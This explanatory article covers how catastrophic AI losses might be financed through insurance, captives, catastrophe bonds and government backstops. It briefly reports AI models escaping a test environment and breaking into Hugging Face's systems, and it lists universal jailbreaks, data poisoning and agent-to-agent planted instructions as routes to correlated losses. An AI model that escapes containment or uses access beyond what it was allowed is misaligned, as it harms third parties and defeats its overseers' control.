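# Financing catastrophic AI losses through captives, pools, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

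## Catastrophic AI losses and who would pay for them today

A catastrophic AI loss is harm that costs more than an advanced AI system's developer and its insurers can pay, and that results from a single event or cause in which the system played a substantial part. None has happened yet. People who study how to finance such a loss mostly borrow from arrangements that governments and insurers built for terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents. They focus mainly on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

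Insurers and writers on AI policy use the word "catastrophic" for losses of different sizes. An insurer will call a loss of a few hundred million dollars catastrophic. Writers on AI policy usually mean something far larger, and some mean human extinction. Insurance and similar forms of financing matter for the losses in between, which are large enough to ruin a developer but small enough that claims could still be filed and paid.

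One such loss is an attack on infrastructure. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers to estimate what hypothetical disasters would cost them. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes one of these scenarios, in which a cyberattack takes down several cloud-computing platforms, and with them hospital records, financial transactions and transport. Attacks on that scale have so far needed skilled teams, but *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives reasons to think this may soon change. Neither of two incidents reported in July 2026 came close to a catastrophe, but both involved AI carrying out attacks. A security firm documented the first ransomware operation in which a human only picked the target and an AI agent did the rest, and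 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In a biological attack, a person or group would use a model to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) lists help with biological weapons among the dangers that many experts warn of. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, tells investors that its best models could usefully assist people seeking dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail. The losses would consist of deaths, medical costs and lost business, and hardly any of the victims would have dealt with the developer.

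A catastrophe could also happen without an attacker. Thousands of unrelated firms now use the same few models, so a model that misreads one kind of medical result or mishandles one kind of regulatory disclosure will do so at every firm that relies on it. CSIS compares this to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty software update crashed computers around the world. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified this dependence on a few models as the clearest example of a risk that is new to insurers. They regard most of the other threats as familiar risks involving a new tool.

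### How payers divide a large loss

A firm that buys insurance pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for defined losses up to a limit. The firm normally bears the first part of any loss, called the retention. Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, to pass on part of their risk. When a risk is too big for one insurer, several payers each cover one band of loss, called a layer, and the stacked layers form a coverage tower.

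In a hypothetical industry of five developers, each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $20 billion loss. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. The expected loss, which is the probability times the size, is $200 million a year for each developer and $1 billion for all five. If one developer retains the first $1 billion of a loss, insurers could cover the layer from $1 billion to $5 billion, and another payer the layer from $5 billion to $20 billion. An accident costing $12 billion would then cost the developer $1 billion, the insurers $4 billion and the top payer $7 billion. An accident costing $25 billion would use up all three layers and leave $5 billion with no payer.

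Whose loss it is also matters. A developer whose data centre burns down suffers its own loss. S&P Global expects total insurable values of $20 billion to $30 billion at a single site, more than it thinks insurers will be able to cover in full, but the owner knows roughly what the building is worth before the fire. Third-party liability, the legal duty to compensate other people for harm done to them, has no such ceiling, because the amount depends on who gets hurt and what a court decides. Most of the harm in an attack or a model failure would fall under third-party liability.

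Four other arrangements can fill layers that ordinary insurers will not sell:

- A captive is an insurer that belongs to the firm it insures, or to a group of such firms.
- A mutual is an insurer whose policyholders own it and share its losses and surpluses.
- A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens.
- A backstop is a government's promise to pay losses above what private payers cover.

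### What developers can buy now

No frontier developer is known to have anything like the tower above. In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic admits that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes, Anthropic adds that one insurer, or the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Capacity is the capital that insurers and reinsurers are willing to commit to a type of risk.

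Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against later shareholder lawsuits, which gives them reason to list too many. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found over 90 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus, about a third of the document. The warning is therefore not an estimate of how likely or how large a loss would be. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A $20 billion loss would be about thirteen times as large. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit.

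The only public figure for OpenAI's insurance cover is disputed. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with Aon as its broker. Another person told the newspaper that the true amount was significantly lower. Dey, who summarised the story for Reuters, adds that all the sources agreed the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits against the company, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Some accounts, including The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, give the $300 million figure without mentioning the dispute. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5% of a $20 billion loss.

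Kevin Kalinich of Aon attributes the developers' limited cover to a shortage of supply rather than an unwillingness to pay, and told the *Financial Times* that the insurance sector lacks "enough capacity" for model providers. In a mature line such as property, by comparison, a single large American company can buy cover worth billions, according to CSIS. Specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, mainly to firms that use the models, but they cover each customer for at most $25 million to $50 million.

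Kalinich explained the shortage a month later, saying that insurers cannot afford for an AI provider to make "a mistake that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues take him to mean that insurers could absorb even a very large loss at one firm, but would struggle if one upstream error led to claims from many firms. Insurers call this accumulation risk. A large insurer could easily pay a single $2 million claim, but ten thousand such claims would total $20 billion.

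### Silent cover and the exclusions

If an AI catastrophe happened today, much of what insurers paid would be for risks they had never meant to cover. Most businesses hold policies for general liability, professional errors, cyber incidents or crime that were written without AI in mind. A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI may provide silent cover, meaning that the insurer owes money for a harm it did not price. Which policy applies can depend on how a lawyer describes the event. Leung and colleagues point out that a fabricated legal citation looks like professional negligence, while a fake video of an executive looks like crime or a cyber incident.

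Insurers faced a similar problem after the NotPetya malware of 2017, which led to claims under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's of London then required all its property reinsurance policies to state explicitly, by 2020, whether they covered cyberattacks.

CSIS cites a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimates that silent AI cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The exact share deserves some caution because AIUC sells AI insurance and gains when insurers and their customers worry about the gap. Testudo has the same interest, and its chief executive told S&P Global that many insurers do not know they could be exposed to lawsuits over injuries linked to chatbots. The general picture looks sound, since EconoFact, which does not sell insurance,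 also concludes that existing cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI risks.

Since late 2025 insurers have been moving to address AI explicitly in their policies, mostly by excluding it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Because the wording covers alleged use, a plaintiff's assertion that AI was involved is enough for the insurer to refuse a claim. An exclusion that required proof should be harder to apply, since EconoFact notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI had any part in, for example, a cyberattack.

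CSIS reports that the Insurance Services Office's exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. The office publishes standard wordings for American insurers. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions during the year, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. In July the office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

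These figures count permissions to exclude AI, which an insurer may never use. AIG obtained approval but said it had no current plans to apply the exclusion. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described the market in September as split, with no clear standard. In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported a warning from John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". By mid-November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most of the businesses concerned had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). So in late 2026 silent cover is still common, but it shrinks as policies come up for renewal, which reduces insurers' share of the harm without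 reducing the harm itself.

### Who is left to pay

If one of the five imaginary developers caused its $20 billion loss tomorrow and had cover like OpenAI's, its own insurers would pay at most $300 million. Insurers of the harmed firms would also pay part of the loss, depending on how many of those firms' policies are still silent on AI. Others would bear the rest.

Shareholders would bear the loss first. According to Semafor, OpenAI had raised about $60 billion and Anthropic $32 billion by October 2025, and both had considered using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive. But that money has other uses. Mills reports $750 billion in computing commitments in Anthropic's prospectus, and some of the company's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, which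 is less than the imagined loss even before expenses. A developer could try to sell new shares, but buyers would be hard to find in the weeks after a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if the company runs out of money, its remaining debts to victims go unpaid.

If a faulty model caused the losses, business customers would bear a large share of them. OpenAI's standard terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large providers promise to protect their customers against claims. Under the cap, a firm that spent $100,000 on the model in that period and lost $2 million through its error could recover at most $100,000. If the firm's own insurer has excluded AI, the firm or whoever it harmed would bear the other $1.9 million.

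People who never signed a contract are free of that cap and can sue for their full losses. They would still have to establish who was at fault. Fasken's *Insurers could pull back from AI coverage* (2025), a law firm note, explains that this is difficult because responsibility may be spread across the developer, the model provider, the company that built the product and the person using it. The Hugging Face break-in is a small example of the problem. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report in September 2026.

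The remaining payer is the state. The United States has no backstop for AI losses, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one. Even without a backstop, the government would pay a good deal, because it could not leave hospitals offline or an epidemic untreated. It might well also come under pressure to rescue the developer. Congress created the terrorism backstop in 2002, after insurers withdrew cover following the September 11 attacks. If a government waited until after an AI catastrophe to arrange funding, it would be paying for a risk on which it had never collected premiums or set safety conditions.

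## Why rare, correlated losses are hard to insure

Insurers were turning down risks of this kind long before anyone built a language model. They look for certain conditions in a risk, and most lists of those conditions go back to work that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Leung and colleagues shorten Berliner's list to six and apply it to AI. An everyday error, such as a chatbot inventing an answer for one firm's customer, meets all six. A flaw in a model that thousands of firms use does much worse:

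| Condition | Does a flaw in a widely used model meet it? |
|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes. Nobody can predict the date. |
| Insurers can estimate its likelihood and size | Partly. Developers publish outage histories, but serious failures are few. |
| Losses strike policyholders independently | No. Every firm using the model has the problem at once. |
| The largest possible loss has a ceiling | No. The number of users is large and growing. |
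| Buyers will pay a premium that insurers will accept | No. A premium that covered the worst case would be too high. |
| Nobody causes the loss on purpose or by taking less care once insured | Yes. The insured firms do not control the developer. |

These verdicts are for policies sold to firms that use a model. A policy sold to the developer would cover the very company that decides how much testing the model gets, so the condition about taking care would be much harder to meet. Deliberate attacks strain it too. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect insurers always to struggle with pricing criminal misuse, partly because insurance can itself encourage crime. (Trout works for AIUC, and this is the report behind its estimate of silent cover.)

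According to Trout and colleagues, insurers now handle accumulation risk by setting low policy limits or excluding failures that start with the model's developer. Both measures limit what the insurer pays without reducing the victims' losses.

### Which AI threats insurers cover

Leung and colleagues paired 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gave 1,430 combinations. They found no public position for 969 of them. Of the other 461, they classified 243 (53%) as covered, 127 (28%) as silent and 91 (20%) as excluded.

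The covered threats include invented answers, copyright infringement, leaks of confidential information, and drift, which is a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. Cover is mostly silent, meaning neither expressly granted nor excluded, for employees' unapproved use of AI and for attacks that run up a victim's computing bill. One W. R. Berkley exclusion removes 39 of the 55 threats, while the Insurance Services Office's generative AI exclusion removes only three on a narrow reading. Leung and colleagues regard exclusion as a choice by particular insurers, since others sell cover for many of the same threats. They class a flaw in a widely used model separately, as outside conventional insurance, because they found no product that covers losses that accumulate across many policyholders.

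Leung and colleagues call the 53% figure an upper bound. The coders accepted a product page as evidence of cover, and 14 of the 26 products were already AI policies or endorsements, so the sample leans towards insurers that want the business. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that RAND researchers read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market has declared no position on AI. The two findings are compatible because the first describes products and the second describes insurers. Neither measures how much money backs the cover, so a policy that pays up to $25 million counts the same as one that pays a thousand times more.

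### The limit of pooling

Insurance works best when an insurer has many customers whose losses average out. How well they average out depends on correlation. Take n customers whose yearly losses each have variance s², a measure of how widely a loss swings around its expected value, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their total loss has two parts: n·s² from the customers individually, and n(n−1)·r·s² from all the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

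s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

If r is zero, the variance of the average loss is s²/n, and the insurer can make it as small as it likes by adding customers. If r is above zero, the variance never falls below r·s², however many customers the insurer adds.

If customers' losses have correlation r, the average loss in a pool of any size varies at least as much as it would in a pool of 1/r independent customers. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, the average loss across a million customers is no more predictable than the average across five independent ones.

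Each of the five imaginary developers has a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss. Their expected total loss is $1 billion a year whatever the correlation, but the distribution of that total depends on whether they fail separately or together. The middle row below assumes that half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that strikes all five at once, which makes r about 0.5.

| Cause of the losses | Chance of any loss in a year | Chance the total exceeds $20 billion | Capital needed to pay in 99.9% of years |
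|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9% | 0.1% | $20 billion |
| Half shared | 3.0% | 0.5% | $100 billion |
| Fully shared | 1.0% | 1.0% | $100 billion |

Correlation makes bad years rarer but much worse. In the fully shared case, 99 years in 100 have no loss and the other has a loss of $100 billion. The half-shared case requires just as much capital, because it has a 0.5% annual chance of the same $100 billion loss, and an insurer that wants to be able to pay all its claims in 99.9% of years can accept only a 0.1% chance of falling short.

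### What idle capital costs

An insurer has to hold that capital every year, including years when no catastrophe occurs. Its shareholders want a return at least as high as they could get from similar risks elsewhere, which is called the cost of equity. *Reinsurers post near-record returns, but the numbers have a catch* (Rosanes) reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, puts it at 11.4% for large reinsurers in 2026. The insurer can invest the capital in the meantime, and insurers earned about 4% a year on investments in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the broker Aon reported in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). Premiums have to cover the difference, about 7.4% of the capital each year.

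For the five developers, $20 billion of capital would cost about $1.5 billion a year and $100 billion would cost $7.4 billion, both more than the $1 billion expected loss. The rating agency AM Best estimates a lower cost of equity, 9.6% for 2025, according to Reinsurance News. With that estimate, the two costs fall to $1.1 billion and $5.6 billion, which are still more than the expected loss.

If an insurer sets aside the full amount of a possible loss, the capital costs more than the expected loss whenever the yearly chance of the loss is below the yearly charge for capital. At a charge of 7.4%, this is true of any loss expected less often than about once in 14 years, and a loss with a 1% yearly chance is far rarer than that.

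Each developer's annual premium, calculated as the expected loss plus the cost of capital, would be about $500 million if the losses were independent and $1.7 billion if they shared a cause, ignoring tax and expenses. The higher premium is about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 and would insure against a loss with a 1% chance of happening.

These calculations assume that the capital covers only AI accidents. In practice, a reinsurer uses the same capital to cover Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, which seldom happen in the same year, and each risk bears part of the cost. A reinsurer could share capital in this way between a $20 billion AI loss and its other risks. A $100 billion loss would leave much less capital for those risks, and sharing would not work at all if the AI accident also caused the reinsurer's other losses.

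### How closely AI losses are linked

Nobody has measured the average correlation between firms' AI losses (r), but there is evidence on how many firms depend on the same developers. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments use models from just three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If that is right, two deployments picked at random have at least a one in five chance of sharing a developer. If a tenth of each firm's AI risk came from flaws in the underlying model, r would be about 0.02. Even at that level, an insurer with thousands of such customers would have a pool no steadier than one of about fifty independent customers.

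That calculation covers firms that use the models, whose combined claims could make up one developer's $20 billion loss. The total would reach $100 billion only if something caused losses at all five developers.

Trout and colleagues list several ways that AI losses could become correlated. Attackers might find a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that works on every model. They might poison data that many companies train on, or plant instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. Nearly all agents may come to rely on the same protocol for reaching outside tools, so a flaw in it would expose them all at the same time. The agents also depend on three cloud companies for about 60% of their computing. A single court ruling could also widen every developer's liability at once. American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine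 changed unexpectedly.

Researchers have so far demonstrated the technical attacks only on a small scale, and none has caused a major loss. Some ordinary engineering practices also limit how far a failure spreads. Each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, many applications can switch to a second developer's model if the first fails, and frequent updates give a hidden flaw less time to spread. Switching helps more with outages than with bad answers, because a firm has to notice a failure before it can switch.

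Catastrophe modellers disagree about how much AI adds to the risk of correlated losses. Analysts at the broker Guy Carpenter argue that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that usually concern them, though they expect it to make cyber incidents more frequent and more severe, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. By contrast, a director at CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, warns in Insurance Times (2026) that reliance on a few dominant providers exposes many policyholders to the same failure. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written for CyberCube by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts the possible AI catastrophes into six families. Competition has also led some insurers to extend their cyber policies to cover business lost when a supplier goes down, and S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes the resulting accumulation risk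 as meaningful.

An AI disaster could cause a stock market crash, so that insurers lost money on their investments just as claims arrived. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, so a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could lower share prices generally. Even an insurer that had excluded AI from every policy would then lose money on its investments. Investment losses affect reinsurers' capital in ordinary times too. They slowed its growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026), although the total still rose by $5 billion.

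### When nobody knows the probability

The example has assumed that each developer's chance of an accident is exactly 1%, but a real insurer would have to guess. Suppose it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and is the same for all five developers. The average is still 1% and the expected loss is still $1 billion. But even if the accidents themselves are independent, the chance of two or more in a year rises from 0.10% to 0.17%. The original $20 billion, which only just met the 99.9% standard, is no longer enough. The insurer would need $40 billion, and the extra capital would cost another $1.5 billion a year.

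Insurers add a surcharge, called an ambiguity premium, for this kind of doubt. They also worry that developers know more about their own systems than any underwriter does. A careful developer will go without cover if the price is too high for it, while a careless one may find the same price a bargain. The insurer then ends up with a disproportionate number of bad risks.

In most lines of business, insurers gradually learn from claims how often losses occur and how large they are. AI models change too fast for that. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. By AIUC's own rough count, incidents per unit of AI use fell about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Over much the same period, the worst cases went from an airline chatbot describing a refund policy that did not exist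 to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer extrapolating from the early record would have overestimated how often losses occur and underestimated their size.

Insurers have few claims to learn from. Leung and colleagues found no published loss record for any of the AI policies they examined, and two of the main specialists had been selling cover for less than two years. In a follow-up, they compared the policies with 3,054 reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered drift, which accounted for none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common kind of recent incident.

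Trout and colleagues think that tests can provide much of the information insurers usually get from claims data. In red-teaming, people try hard to make a system fail, and the worst result helps to set an upper estimate for the size of a loss. In a performance evaluation, testers run the system on the kind of work it will do and count the failures, which gives a frequency. Multiplying size by frequency, and then by how much the customer uses the system, gives an expected loss. Tests also measure the current product rather than its predecessors, and they can distinguish a well-guarded product from a poorly guarded one built on the same model. Nuclear power provides a precedent, since insurers rated accident risk quite accurately by the 1970s with very little data. Trout and colleagues partly credit the insurers' engineers, who inspected the plants.

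AIUC ties its own policies to an audit standard, so it gains if insurers accept this argument. The argument is still good for common failures, but it is much weaker for catastrophes because testing can't readily show that a failure is extremely rare. If a system runs N times without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that a catastrophe happens less than once in a billion tasks would take about three billion runs without one, and those runs would have to resemble whatever real users and attackers will try. Trout and colleagues largely accept this point, exempting frontier catastrophes from their main case and describing accumulation as the most uncertain part of the price.

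If a perfect test established that each developer's chance of a loss was exactly 1%, the ambiguity premium would disappear, but the fully shared case would still need $100 billion of capital at $7.4 billion a year. Testers could learn something about correlation by running the same attacks on all five developers' models and recording how often the safeguards fail together.

### Possible losses and reinsurers' capital

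Reinsurance News reports that, by Aon's measure, the world's reinsurers had a record $800 billion of capital on 30 June 2026, up $15 billion in six months. That includes $144.5 billion of alternative capital, which comes from outside investors such as buyers of catastrophe bonds. Gallagher Re's *reinsurance market report results for half year 2026* (2026) gives a figure of $688 billion, using a narrower definition.

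Cyberattacks are the insured risk closest to catastrophic AI losses, and published estimates of what they could cost run to tens of billions of dollars. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports modelling by Gallagher Re and two insurers, which suggests that a single malware attack could cost insurers a full year of worldwide cyber premiums. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects those premiums at $16.4 billion for 2026. An older Guy Carpenter estimate, reported in Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could reach $33.4bn*, is that the industry could lose up to $33.4 billion in a year so bad that it should come once in two centuries. For larger disasters, the table uses American losses from Trout and colleagues, in 2026 dollars. These include uninsured harm, so they are not strictly comparable with the cyber figures.

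| Event | Estimated loss | Share of $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Malware attack costing a year of cyber premiums | $16.4 billion | 2% |
| One developer's accident in the example | $20 billion | 2.5% |
| Once-in-200-years cyber loss | Up to $33.4 billion | 4% |
| All five developers at once | $100 billion | 12.5% |
| September 11 attacks, including lost output | About $150 billion | 19% |
| COVID-19, health-related losses only | Over $10 trillion | Over 1,250% |

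A general lack of capital cannot explain why insurers spent 2026 excluding AI from their policies. Reinsurers appear able to absorb a $20 billion loss easily. Gallagher Re calculates that they could absorb $50 billion to $75 billion of losses beyond the normal catastrophes of late 2026 and still earn their cost of equity for the year, as Rosanes reports. The broker sees finding uses for all this capital as the main challenge, according to Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026).

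The $800 billion in capital already backs every other risk that reinsurers have taken on, and they commit only a small part of it to any risk they find hard to model. Insurers have been modelling cyber risk for years, but none had bought a $1 billion tower of reinsurance against extreme cyber losses until one did in January 2026. Covering a single AI developer's losses between $1 billion and $5 billion would take four times that amount.

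Some losses would be too large even for willing reinsurers. Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics concluded in September 2026 that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed what private companies can carry (reported in Hinton 2026, *Swiss Re*). For AI, Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above. The five developers' combined losses would pass $50 billion about once in 100,000 years if their accidents were independent, but about once in 100 years if the accidents shared a single cause.

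## How cover changes what a developer spends on safety

Who pays for a catastrophe also affects how hard a developer works to prevent one. Economists study this with a simple model of accidents. Let x be a developer's yearly spending on safety, p(x) the yearly chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the size of the loss. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)L

and it is lowest when the last dollar spent on safety reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. A developer that had to pay for the whole loss would face the same total and would choose the same x.

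Suppose one of the five imaginary developers could run a safety programme that costs $50 million a year and halves its 1% chance of a $20 billion loss. The expected loss would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, saving society twice what the programme costs.

### Developers that cannot pay for the harm

A developer that could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt would decline the programme. Victims or taxpayers bear any harm beyond A, the most the developer can pay, so it minimises x + p(x)A instead. The programme would cost it $50 million but save it only $25 million, by cutting its expected payments from $50 million a year to $25 million. The programme pays for itself only if A is at least $10 billion, because half a percent of $10 billion is $50 million.

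Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986) analysed such companies in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In one example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets might both build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm and spend too little on running it safely, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

Shavell also proved that a company with few enough assets takes no care, and that above some point its care rises with its assets. The table applies this to the imaginary developer, assuming that it can buy safety in any amount and that each further $50 million a year halves the remaining risk.

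| Most the developer can pay | Yearly safety spending it chooses | Remaining yearly chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Nothing | 1% |
| $10 billion | $24 million | 0.72% |
| $15 billion | $53 million | 0.48% |
| $20 billion | $74 million | 0.36% |

A developer in the top row would also spend nothing if the possible loss were $200 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exhaust any plausible insurance and bankrupt the company, which would then have no financial reason to prevent further harm.

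Developers differ widely in what they can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could clearly pay. Many start-ups could not, and Trout was unsure whether OpenAI or Anthropic could raise the money in time. (AIUC, Trout's employer, did not fund this research.)

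A developer valued near $1 trillion in 2026 is in a stronger position, since a $20 billion loss would be 2% of its value. That value is not cash, and a catastrophe could destroy much of it. But even if nine-tenths disappeared, the remaining $100 billion would be five times the loss, and the company could pay by selling new shares if it found buyers. For the largest developers, then, the judgment-proof problem begins at losses far above $20 billion.

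Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness, a developer's inability to pay full damages, as the main reason to insure AI developers, and was surprised to conclude that other problems matter more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run OpenAI and xAI much differently if the companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident.

### Flat premiums and premiums that follow risk

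Insurance can make a developer more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the price. In the table below, every premium equals the insurer's expected claims, and the costs exclude the $50 million for the programme.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the programme | Yearly cost with it | Does the developer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover, can pay $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
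| No cover, can pay $5 billion | $50 million | $25 million | No |
| Full cover, flat premium | $200 million | $200 million | No |
| Full cover, premium follows risk | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Pays the first $5 billion itself, premium follows risk on the next $5 billion | $100 million | $50 million | Just worth it |

With full cover at a flat premium, the developer gains nothing from being careful. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. If the insurer can observe the safety programme and halve the premium in response, the developer has as much reason to run the programme as a company that could pay for the whole loss does. In the last row, the developer can reach the $10 billion threshold by combining its own money with cover.

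In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005), Shavell found that cover weakens the incentive to take care in two ways when insurers cannot observe care. The insurer bears part of the loss, and the premium reduces the money the company has at stake. Someone with $100,000 who pays a $10,000 premium has only $90,000 left to lose.

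Real premiums also include the cost of capital. In the previous section's example, where the five developers' accidents were independent, each paid about $500 million a year, of which $300 million was for capital. If a developer halved its risk, its expected claims would fall by $100 million, but the insurer would still need enough capital to pay $20 billion, so the premium would fall by only a fifth. That saving would still justify the programme, though a developer that had halved its risk may find the discount small.

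A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy cover. A developer with only $5 billion to pay claims expects to pay $50 million a year without insurance, while full cover would cost at least $200 million. Three-quarters of that premium would pay for harm it could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell showed that a company that cares only about its average profit would never buy such cover, which is why Trout and others want governments to require it.

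How well a premium can follow risk depends on what the insurer can check. According to Shavell, insurers can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device, but they struggle to judge behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators. With an AI developer, an inspector could similarly confirm that the company restricts access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but would find it harder to judge whether staff tested the model for dangerous abilities thoroughly or in a hurry. Trout cites several reports of leading developers rushing such tests, or running them only after release.

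An insurer that cannot adjust its price precisely can still refuse to cover any developer that does not run the safety programme, but this works only if the developer needs the cover.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Besides setting prices, insurers inspect factories, write safety codes and pay for research. Some legal scholars think they can do part of a regulator's job. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that private insurers are better than governments at collecting and using some kinds of safety information, and could sometimes create better incentives.

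Trout's 2025 paper tries to establish when this happens. Insurance can reduce harm overall only if companies were taking too little care without it, and if insurers' efforts at prevention outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates. Trout thinks frontier developers clearly meet the first condition, at least for catastrophes that would harm people other than their customers. (Customers can punish an unreliable product by leaving, so developers already have good reason to fix everyday errors.)

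Several pressures push developers to take too little care, even if they could pay for an accident. They are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and preventing a very rare disaster wins them few customers. When one developer pays for safety research, its competitors benefit too. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so each would prefer that the others pay for prevention. Trout also expects the company that most underestimates the danger to build the most powerful systems fastest.

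An insurer covering all five developers would benefit from safety research used by any of them, and would gain nothing from one developer releasing a model before the others.

Trout finds that insurers work hardest at prevention under these conditions:

- They cover a few large customers for large sums. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
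- They have knowingly accepted a catastrophic risk, so they cannot afford to wait for claims to teach them about it.
- They specialise in one industry, or their policyholders own them.
- They face little competition. Otherwise a rival can offer a lower premium to a customer that the first insurer has paid to make safer.
- The law makes clear who must pay for which harms.

Inspection is expensive, so an insurer has more reason to pay for it on a large policy. If an insurer covers $10 billion of a developer's loss and gets the developer to halve a 1% annual risk of that loss, expected claims fall by $50 million a year, which would pay for a large team of engineers. The same improvement on a $1 million policy would save $5,000 a year.

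Fire insurance provides some of the oldest examples. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) reports that Philadelphia insurers encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment as the city grew in the 1700s. According to CSIS, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most American state and local governments now adopt model codes from private bodies like it. Car insurers later paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags, and deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. After the law made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945.

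Nuclear power is closer to the AI case because its insurers had few customers and little accident data. The specialist insurer's engineers give each plant a rating that affects its premium. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one in 20,000 years.

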